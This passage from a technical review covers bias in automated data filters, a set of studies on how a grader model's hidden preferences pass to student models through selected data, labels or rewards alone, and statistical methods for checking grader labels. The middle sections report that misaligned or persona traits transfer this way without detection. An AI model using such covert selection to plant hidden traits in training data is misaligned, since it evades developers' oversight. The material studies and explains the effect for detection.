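Scorers can also respond to how a text is written. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. The new format would reverse the FineWeb-Edu scorer's decision for about 7% of documents and let in text it would otherwise have excluded.

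Quality filters can remove text because of ordinary differences in language. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters, including language models that rate quality, on web text in African American Language and in mainstream white American English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the text in African American Language. An automatic detector flagged African American Language in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

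These figures don't isolate the effect of dialect, because the two sets of web text also differed in subject and source, and a filter for educational text will remove a lot of casual writing in any dialect. The detector was also unreliable. Speakers of African American Language found its features in fewer than half of the flagged texts they checked. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compares paired texts in the two varieties, which separates dialect from these other differences better. Reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language versions, and often gave them lower scores.

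The problem predates the use of large models as graders. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate writing as high quality if it came from larger schools or from wealthier, urban areas.

### Skew in image data

Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, as a filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs. The filter kept 30% of all pairs but 48% of those with English text. It also widened some existing imbalances in the data. In a sample of photographs with one face, an automatic classifier labelled 42% more faces as male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Such classifiers make mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

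*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a filter for beauty that learned from people's ratings and helped select training images for Stable Diffusion. The test used about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. No image from the departments covering Islamic art, Egyptian art, Greek and Roman art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached the commonly used cut-off of 6.5.

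Only 177 images in the whole museum collection reached that score, so a lower cut-off of 6 is more informative. It keeps 21% of the European paintings, but only 0.1% of the Islamic art and 0.03% of the European sculpture and decorative arts. Much of the skew may therefore come from flat pictures scoring higher than photographs of objects. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the selected images would have very little Islamic art to learn from.

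This kind of narrowing can raise scores on standard tests. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared vision-language models trained only on English image-text pairs with models trained on pairs from all languages, whose text was translated into English. The filter was a simple language rule, not a grading model. The English-only models did better on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%) but worse at recognising landmarks around the world (43.8% against 49.5%). A developer who checked only ImageNet would have kept the filter. Training on the worldwide data first and then briefly on English pairs improved the models' knowledge of other regions without lowering scores on the standard tests.

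## Can the grader's preferences pass through the choice of data alone?

A developer could find the gaps left by a biased filter by counting how many examples of each kind it kept. A grader might also pass on a preference unrelated to the content of the data, and counting would not reveal it. Several teams have produced this effect since 2025, mostly with graders that they had given a preference on purpose.

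### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known version, a model writes the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a study that *Nature* published in April 2026. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on them. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning.

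The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked solutions instead of numbers. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many examples and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably detected the trait.

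The main limit is that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a teacher and student share starting weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher.

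In these experiments, the teacher wrote every answer that the student learned from. A grader that labels data usually writes nothing the student sees, so it can influence the student only through the choice of examples or scores.

### Eight versions of one photograph

Suppose a dataset holds eight copies of the circle diagram that differ only in slight cropping and compression. Developers routinely keep one copy and delete the others, and which one they keep hardly seems to matter. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision—Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader can pass on a preference through this choice alone.

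The researchers fine-tuned four copies of a vision-language model on text-only questions whose answer was always "owl". They trained four neutral copies to name eight animals equally often. Both groups then graded 8,000 photographs with captions written by people, after the researchers had screened out photographs and captions with owls. A program had made eight versions of each photograph by trimming up to 2% from each edge, slightly changing the brightness, contrast and colour, and compressing the result. The graders calculated how probable the human caption was given each version, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score. The instructions didn't mention owls.

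The team then trained fresh copies of the original model on each group's selection. These students saw the same photographs and captions in the same order, and only the versions differed. Afterwards they answered 128 questions without images, such as which of eight listed animals they would choose to guard an imaginary castle. The team did this three times with newly trained graders, which gave 384 answers per group:

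| Model | Photographs on which the two groups of graders chose different versions | Owl answers after neutral grading | Owl answers after owl grading | Rise in owl's relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | about 1,800 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | about 2,500 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL | about 3,800 | 28.6% | 39.1% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | about 4,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 39% |

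The last column, the more sensitive measure, compares the probability the student gives to "owl" with the average for the other seven animals. Students of two separate neutral groups also differed on this measure, by between 1% (Qwen3-VL) and 11% (Gemma 4).

Only Qwen3-VL clearly changed its answers. In the other three models, the gap was between two and five answers out of 384, so almost all the evidence for them comes from the probabilities. The Qwen3-VL result seems reliable. Retraining its students with two new sets of random seeds gave gaps of 8.6 and 9.9 percentage points, and a repeat with new photographs and new graders raised owl's relative probability by 52%.

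The change was also much narrower than the general preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues saw. The selection made students more likely to pick "owl" from a fixed list, but when the team asked for an animal without listing options, students of the owl graders named owls about as often as the others did. The differences ranged from 2.5 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

Graders that favoured camels, oak trees or Ronald Reagan shifted students towards those answers in the same way in most of the models tested. When asked about a favourite US president, the Qwen3-VL student answered "Reagan" 7.8% of the time, up from 4.2%.

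### Would any change of images have done it?

Swapping thousands of images might shift a student's answers whatever the grader prefers, so Kim and colleagues trained 240 more students on random swaps. For half, a program picked as many photographs as the graders had disagreed on and switched each to a random version. For the other half, it switched the photographs the graders had disagreed on to versions that neither group had chosen. The student of the owl graders gave "owl" a higher relative probability than the random-swap student in 235 of the 240 comparisons. All five exceptions were in LLaVA-1.5, where the effect was weakest. The comparisons share the same few reference students, so they aren't 240 independent tests, but they make it unlikely that the amount of change explains the result.

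Image compression was another possible explanation, because the owl graders in both Qwen models tended to choose slightly more compressed versions. When the team chose versions at random but matched the compression levels exactly, the rise in owl's relative probability fell from 22% to 5% in Qwen2.5-VL and disappeared in Qwen3-VL. The features that do carry the preference are still unknown.

The students could also pass the preference on. Kim and colleagues had the first students write captions for about 8,000 new images, then trained new models on those captions. No caption contained an owl-related word from the team's list. Even so, the Qwen3-VL models trained on captions from the owl graders' students named owls in 37.2% of answers, compared with 30.2% for the neutral group. In LLaVA-1.5 the gap was only 0.3 points, and the effect did not meet the team's criterion in a repeat.

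### Chosen subsets, labels and scores

Three text-only studies found that other forms of grading can pass on a trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to filtering. It used a model with a hidden instruction to select examples from an existing preference dataset, in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer. Students trained on the selected examples took on the instructed behaviour. Some replied in Spanish although the data contained none, and others adopted the persona of an evil ruler. This method selected examples specifically for fitting the instruction, whereas the graders in the photograph study only scored captions.

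In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference just by choosing between answers. An ordinary student wrote several number lists for each prompt, and a judge instructed to love cats, lions or pandas marked the best and worst. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for the judge's animal, and training on the reversed labels lowered it. The effect was weakest for pandas. The labels reflected only how the instruction changed the judge's scores. An ordinary judge's labels would also reflect every other quality it scores, which could mask a preference this faint.

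*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. The students, two small models from the Llama and Qwen families, wrote invented words or lists of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared each run with one in which the judge preferred a different animal.

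The team tried 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student shifted towards its judge's animal by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests. The typical shift changed the odds between the two animals by only about 6%. The team sampled students' answers in twelve combinations and found a change in only two, which could be due to chance. In two combinations, the team removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the shift disappeared.

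Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only syllables or numbers. By the end of training, the students' preferred style had shifted in six of twelve combinations, four times towards the judge's preference and twice away from it. A judge's hidden preference can therefore shift a student's preference in either direction.

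The studies differ most on whether a trait can cross from one family of models to another:

| Study | What the teacher or grader supplied | Did the trait cross between families? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Lists of numbers | Not reliably |
| Kim and colleagues | Choice of image version | Not detected |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | Choice of preference examples | Yes |
| Magistrali and colleagues | Better-or-worse labels | Not tested |
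| Kim and Choi | Scores for the student's attempts | Not detected |

Belonging to the same model family wasn't enough either. In the photograph study, selections by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had no detectable effect on the 13-billion-parameter version, and selections by Qwen2.5-VL had none on Qwen3-VL. In Kim and Choi's study, larger judges from the student's own family also failed.

### How tiny effects add up

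Aden-Ali and colleagues explain their result with a log-linear account, which treats the effects of training examples as roughly additive on a logarithmic scale of probability. Almost every example makes many unrelated behaviours very slightly more or less probable. For instance, an answer about cooking might nudge a model towards owls by an amount too small to measure. These nudges mostly cancel out in an ordinary dataset, but they accumulate if the selection favours examples that nudge the same way.

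Suppose every example nudges the student towards or away from owls by the same tiny amount. In a random set of 10,000 examples, the two counts typically differ by about √10,000 = 100. If a grader's preference tilts the choice so that 52% of the examples nudge towards owls, the difference is 5,200 − 4,800 = 400, four times what chance usually produces. In a set of 100 examples, the same tilt gives a difference of only 4, less than the 10 that chance typically produces. Reading examples one at a time wouldn't reveal the tilt in a dataset of any size.

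Syla and Li (2026) add in lecture notes that such data probably strengthen tendencies a model already has rather than teach it anything new. The photograph study fits this view, because the model whose answers changed most, Qwen3-VL, already named owls in more than a quarter of its answers after neutral grading.

The account may also explain why chosen preference examples transferred between model families when the other signals didn't. It assumes that an example shifts different models in roughly the same direction. That is plausible for ordinary answers, whose meaning most models represent in similar ways, but less so for number lists or compression levels, which carry little meaning. Kim and Choi's measurements are consistent with this. Judges built on another model also scored texts differently depending on their animal, but their scores correlated only weakly with those of the student's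 own judge (at most 0.12). The judges were alike mainly in that they gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name.

Data may carry a teacher's preference even when a student trained on them doesn't pick it up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's preference from datasets that had not changed the student. When they altered how the student trained, it picked up the preference.

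### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number-list experiment at many ranks. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights.

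The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without a system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

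In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trace the peak at middling ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but small add-ons need larger steps. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

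Feng and colleagues found that full training can also transfer the trait, but it needs vastly more data. Other methods that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, though one might expect them to weaken it. They also saw weak transfer between different base models, so a shared base model may not be strictly necessary.

The reply seems convincing on the narrow point that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA as such, since Kim and colleagues also found it when they trained all of LLaVA's language weights on the selected photographs. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect varies greatly with training choices a developer might make for unrelated reasons, and Feng and colleagues didn't dispute that it depends on the prompt.

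The low-rank results make more sense if the student is learning something very simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction to love owls acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs. When they undid the change along that direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Preferences for animals such as raccoons and giraffes, for which the vector had no effect on the original model, didn't transfer.

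This would explain why a small add-on is enough, and why different models rarely influence each other, since they represent the same concept with different vectors. But Blank and colleagues studied data that a teacher wrote, and nobody seems to have shown that a student learns such a vector from data that a grader only selected. The vector explanation is compatible with the log-linear one, in which many small effects push the student in a common direction.

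### What this means for an ordinary rating

These experiments show that a grader's preferences can pass through the choice of data alone, but not how much bias an ordinary difficulty rating carries, because in the main experiments the researchers deliberately gave the grader an extreme preference.

Kim and colleagues also tested a milder preference, using graders trained on answers of which only half named owls. These graders still answered "owl" every time, but the probabilities behind their answers had shifted only 5–8% as far as the extreme graders' had, on a logarithmic scale, and the effect on students nearly vanished. In Qwen3-VL, owl's relative probability rose by 7%, compared with 48% under the extreme graders in the same test. In the other three models, it changed by 2% or less in either direction, compared with rises of 11–40%. An unmodified grader's preference for an animal is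 probably weaker still, though its preferences about tone or style may not be.

An ordinary rating, such as "2 out of 5", is also a much coarser signal than the exact model probabilities that all four studies of selection and scoring mainly relied on, particularly when most of a grader's scores are 3 or 4. In a development test with LLaVA-1.5, the effect fell by about two-thirds when the graders chose from two versions of each photograph instead of eight. Methods such as DOSE, which use a model's probabilities directly as quality scores, are closer to these experiments.

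Coarse labels don't fully prevent the transfer, though. Magistrali and colleagues' labels recorded only which answer was better, and Kim and Choi detected no change in two combinations when they replaced the judge's scores with ranks. A large dataset may not dilute the effect either. When Kim and colleagues enlarged the set from 8,000 to 40,000 photographs but kept to three passes through it, the rise in owl's relative probability grew from 43% to 74% in Qwen3-VL, and it also grew in the other two models they tested.

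The relationship between grader and student probably matters most. If GPT-4o rates questions for a Qwen student, meaningless signals such as compression levels are unlikely to pass a preference to the student. The risk is greater in self-grading, where grader and student often share a base model and the grading is also most likely to be circular. Aden-Ali and colleagues' result suggests that an unrelated grader may offer little protection against preferences that show in the meaning of the examples. Selecting by difficulty means choosing between questions with different content, which leaves more room for such preferences than choosing between copies of one photograph.

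None of these studies directly tested ordinary difficulty ratings. To do that, researchers could have an unmodified grader rate a pool of questions, then train one student on questions chosen by those ratings and another on a random set with the same topics and success rates. They would then ask both students about unrelated topics, and repeat the comparison with a grader built on a different base model.

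## How can the labels be checked before training?

Hidden preferences are hard to test for, but developers can measure a grader's ordinary mistakes before training with little effort. Suppose a grader has labelled 100,000 image questions, 40,000 of them "keep" and the rest "drop". The developer draws 500 of the 100,000 at random and gets a trusted label for each.

The source of the trusted labels depends on what "keep" means. If it means the question is sound, people check the image, wording and answer key. If it means the difficulty suits the student, the student attempts the questions. At 64 attempts per question, the 500 questions take 32,000 attempts, compared with 6.4 million for the full set. The student's success rates also have sampling error, so a few questions near the cut-off will get the wrong trusted label.

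The sample has to include questions that the grader dropped. Checking only the kept questions would show how many bad ones got through but not how many good ones the grader dropped.

Software can also search for label errors, usually by training a model on the labels and flagging those to which the model assigns low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 document images, explains that this fails when errors are frequent and consistent, because the model learns the errors as if they were correct and assigns them high probability. Finding the true error rate then requires human review.

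### Measuring the grader's errors

Say the 500 trusted labels give these results:

| | Grader keeps | Grader drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good questions | 134 | 33 | 167 |
| Bad questions | 67 | 266 | 333 |
| Total | 201 | 299 | 500 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good questions that the grader keeps, which is 134/167 = 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad questions that it keeps, which is 67/333 = 0.20. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.74 to 0.86 for the TPR and 0.16 to 0.24 for the FPR.

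This grader labels about 400 of the 500 questions correctly, or 80%, but labelling every question "drop" would already be right 67% of the time. In the full set, a third of the questions it keeps, about 13,300, are bad, and it drops about 6,600 good ones.

The overall rates could also hide a category that the grader handles badly, like the former capitals that students stopped naming. If a tenth of the questions are about charts, the sample has about 50 of them, and perhaps 17 of those are good. Suppose the grader kept 9 of those 17, or 53%. The confidence interval runs from about 31% to 74%, so the problem could be mild or severe. Checking another 200 chart questions would narrow the interval to about 11 points either way.

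To keep the extra chart questions from distorting the total, the developer calculates a rate for each category and weights it by the category's share of the full set. The way checks are divided among groups also affects the accuracy of the total. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 text questions by checking 200 answers, grouped by how confident the model said it was. Checking equal numbers from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, while checking numbers in proportion to each group's size gave 2.5, slightly better than the 2.8 or so expected from a simple random sample. Proportional numbers are therefore better for estimating a total, although equal numbers are better for comparing categories.

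Trusted labels can't reveal mistakes that the people checking also make.

### Correcting the total

The grader kept 40% of the questions, but that isn't the share that are good. If the true share is *s*, the grader keeps some good questions and some bad ones:

observed share = TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33

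Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for correcting the scores a grader gives to a model's answers.

The formula corrects the total without correcting any individual labels. The developer now knows that about 33,000 questions are good, but the "keep" pile still holds the same 40,000 questions, and the calculation doesn't show which of them are bad.

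The formula's estimate is also imprecise, because any error in the estimated rates grows when the formula divides by TPR − FPR. In this example, the 95% interval for the true share is 0.27 to 0.39. Counting the good questions among the 500, without using the grader's 100,000 labels, gives the same estimate, 0.33, with a narrower interval of 0.29 to 0.37. By Lee and colleagues' analysis, when a third of the questions are good, the grader has to be right about 86% of the time on both good and bad questions before the formula is more precise than a plain count.

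Many graders fall short of that standard. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers on two tests, which gave 56 pairings on each. The formula needed fewer human labels than a plain count in only six of the 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. The comparison even favoured the graders, since it left out the cost of running them and of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure their error rates.

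The formula is more useful for a new batch of questions that has no trusted labels. The new batch can have a different share of good questions from the first, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

Repairing individual labels takes more human work, though software can help choose which labels people check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses the grader's stated confidence to choose which labels people should redo, and replaces the grader's answers with theirs. In four labelling tasks with GPT-4o as the grader, the remaining error rate stayed close to the chosen target, although one version of the method exceeded it somewhat on ImageNet. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) also consider how much a correction would change the final result. They tested this on Kenyan biodiversity records, where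 errors in some labels affect payments more than errors in others. A developer might likewise prioritize questions from a scarce category.

### Getting more from the same 500 labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many model labels with a few trusted ones. It starts from the trusted sample and uses the grader to judge whether that sample was a lucky or unlucky draw:

estimate = good share in the sample + λ × (grader's "keep" share in the full set − its "keep" share in the sample)

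Suppose a different random sample of 500 questions had contained 180 good ones (36%), and the grader had kept 215 of the 500 (43%). The grader kept only 40% of the full set, so this sample probably has a higher share of good questions than the full set does. With λ = 1, the estimate for the full set is 0.36 + (0.40 − 0.43) = 0.33.

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. Plain PPI sets it to 1, while its refinement PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. Here that value is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 0.34. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the method is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. A grader that is too generous inflates both "keep" shares, and subtracting one from the other cancels the bias.

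For the running example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate formula | ±5.9 points | 250 |
| Trusted labels alone | ±4.1 points | 500 |
| Plain PPI | ±3.9 points | 560 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 points | 750 |

The last column is the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses as its main measure of what a grader adds. With PPI++, this grader's 100,000 labels are worth about 250 more trusted ones. Grading a million questions would add little more, because the effective sample size can't exceed 500/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the grader's labels and the trusted ones. Here *r*² is 0.33. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a grader is worth using when *r*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use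 below 0.2, so this one is borderline.

The published comparisons mostly agree with this ranking. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that plain PPI is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with the formula. Uncorrected grader labels gave much narrower intervals, but for some pairs of chatbots, none of the intervals from 1,000 random splits of the data contained the true figure.

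With very few trusted labels, it can help to restrict the grader's estimated error rates to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate that range from the trusted labels and accept a small bias to reduce noise. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating one error rate for questions where the grader was more confident and another for questions where it was less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

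A grader's scores need correction even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo simulated researchers who run significance tests directly on a grader's scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the grader and people agreed almost perfectly. A developer who compares two sources of questions by their average raw scores takes the same risk.

### When one sample has to serve two sources

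Error rates measured on one category of questions can give wrong estimates for another. Suppose the developer measures them on geometry questions (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) and applies them to chart questions. A third of the questions in each category are good, but the grader keeps only half of the good chart questions, while its FPR is still 0.2. It therefore keeps 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 30% of all chart questions, and the formula estimates that (0.30 − 0.20)/0.60 = 17% are good. For geometry, the grader keeps 40% and the formula gives the correct 33%, so the correction widens the gap between two equally good categories from 10 points to 17.

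*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Mistral Large graded the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

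PPI++ put Gemma 15 points ahead when it used the same total number of trusted labels but split them between the two models. This lead is in the right direction but about 10 points too large. Fiedler recommends calculating TPR − FPR for each model and checking whether the values differ, but this check can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the values were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

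PPI's trusted sample has to come from the same pool as the questions it corrects, so a new batch with a different share of good questions needs new trusted labels. The error-rate formula works without new labels only if the grader's error rates haven't changed, and the developer can't confirm that without checking some of the new questions.

### Changing the prompt, the scale and the grader

The grader might have given different labels with a different prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) is a large comparison of prompts and other grader design choices. Ten models judged whether each of 600 answers to very hard questions was correct, with the right answer supplied. Each model used three prompts of increasing detail, each at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 designs.

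The prompt hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it did affect the kind of mistake. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the grader accepted, compared with 52% for the longest. If a grader makes 21 errors in 600 answers, that means 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections with the shortest prompt, and 11 false acceptances and 10 false rejections with the longest. The choice of model affected the kind of mistake even more. On answers that nearly all designs agreed about, some models' errors were all false acceptances and others' were all false rejections. Reasoning effort made no clear difference.

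The accuracy figure is probably too high. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, that answer became the official label, so a mistake they all made counted as correct.

The models also rated the toxicity of about 500 sentences that people had rated from 1 to 7. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were 0.31 points too high on average after conversion, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as a midpoint. Changing only the scale could move a grader's average by as much as 0.93 points, so a developer who keeps everything above a fixed score would keep a very different set of questions. Scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 came slightly closer to the human ratings than the seven-point scales did.

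The developer could run this test on the 500 questions with every combination of three prompts, two scales and two graders. That makes 12 versions and 6,000 calls. Questions whose label changes between versions are good candidates for human review. If the labels are unstable, combining versions may help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' ratings reduced the typical deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

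The developer then needs new trusted labels to measure the chosen version. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) warns against choosing a grader and estimating its error rates on the same data. If all 12 versions had a true positive rate of 0.80 and made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear to reach about 0.85 by luck.

This test misses any mistake that every version makes.

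### Training small students on matched subsets

Even accurate labels may not produce a better student, and only training can test that. Before the full run, the developer can train separate small students on 20,000 questions that the grader kept, 20,000 chosen by a simple rule and 20,000 chosen at random. Each student should train for the same number of steps and ideally on the same amount of text. The final test needs an answer key that the grader didn't write.

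A fourth set, made up of random questions in the same mix of categories as the grader's set, makes the result easier to interpret. If it works as well as the grader's set, the grader was useful only for choosing the mix, and a quota for each category would be enough.

Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, and the random method needs a new random subset for each run. If scores typically vary by 1 point between runs, then with five runs per method a difference of less than about 1.5 points could easily be chance. In *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026), a selected subset first beat a random one by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The team then repeated the training twice with the examples in a different order, and the average gain was only 1.2 points. Both results were statistically significant, but the tests compared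 accuracy at many steps of the same few runs, so they probably overstate the certainty.

The developer should compare the results by category as well as overall, since the overall score can rise even when the score on charts falls. Each category also needs enough test questions, because with only 50, a single answer changes that category's score by 2 percentage points.

Results from small students may not hold for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to test how well small language models rank different mixes of pretraining text. The correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained at much lower rates. This is encouraging for quality labels. Difficulty labels are harder to check with a small student, because a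 question that suits the final student may be impossible for a much smaller one. A short run of the final student is probably a better test for those.

The trial is also the only one of these checks that can detect a preference that the grader passes on through its selection. Trusted labels can't reveal one, because each question the grader keeps may be sound in itself. To look for such a preference, the developer needs the comparison already proposed for difficulty ratings, with a closely matched random set and questions about unrelated topics. This test is partial, because it can find only preferences the developer thinks to ask about, and a small student built on a different base model may not pick up a preference that the final student would.
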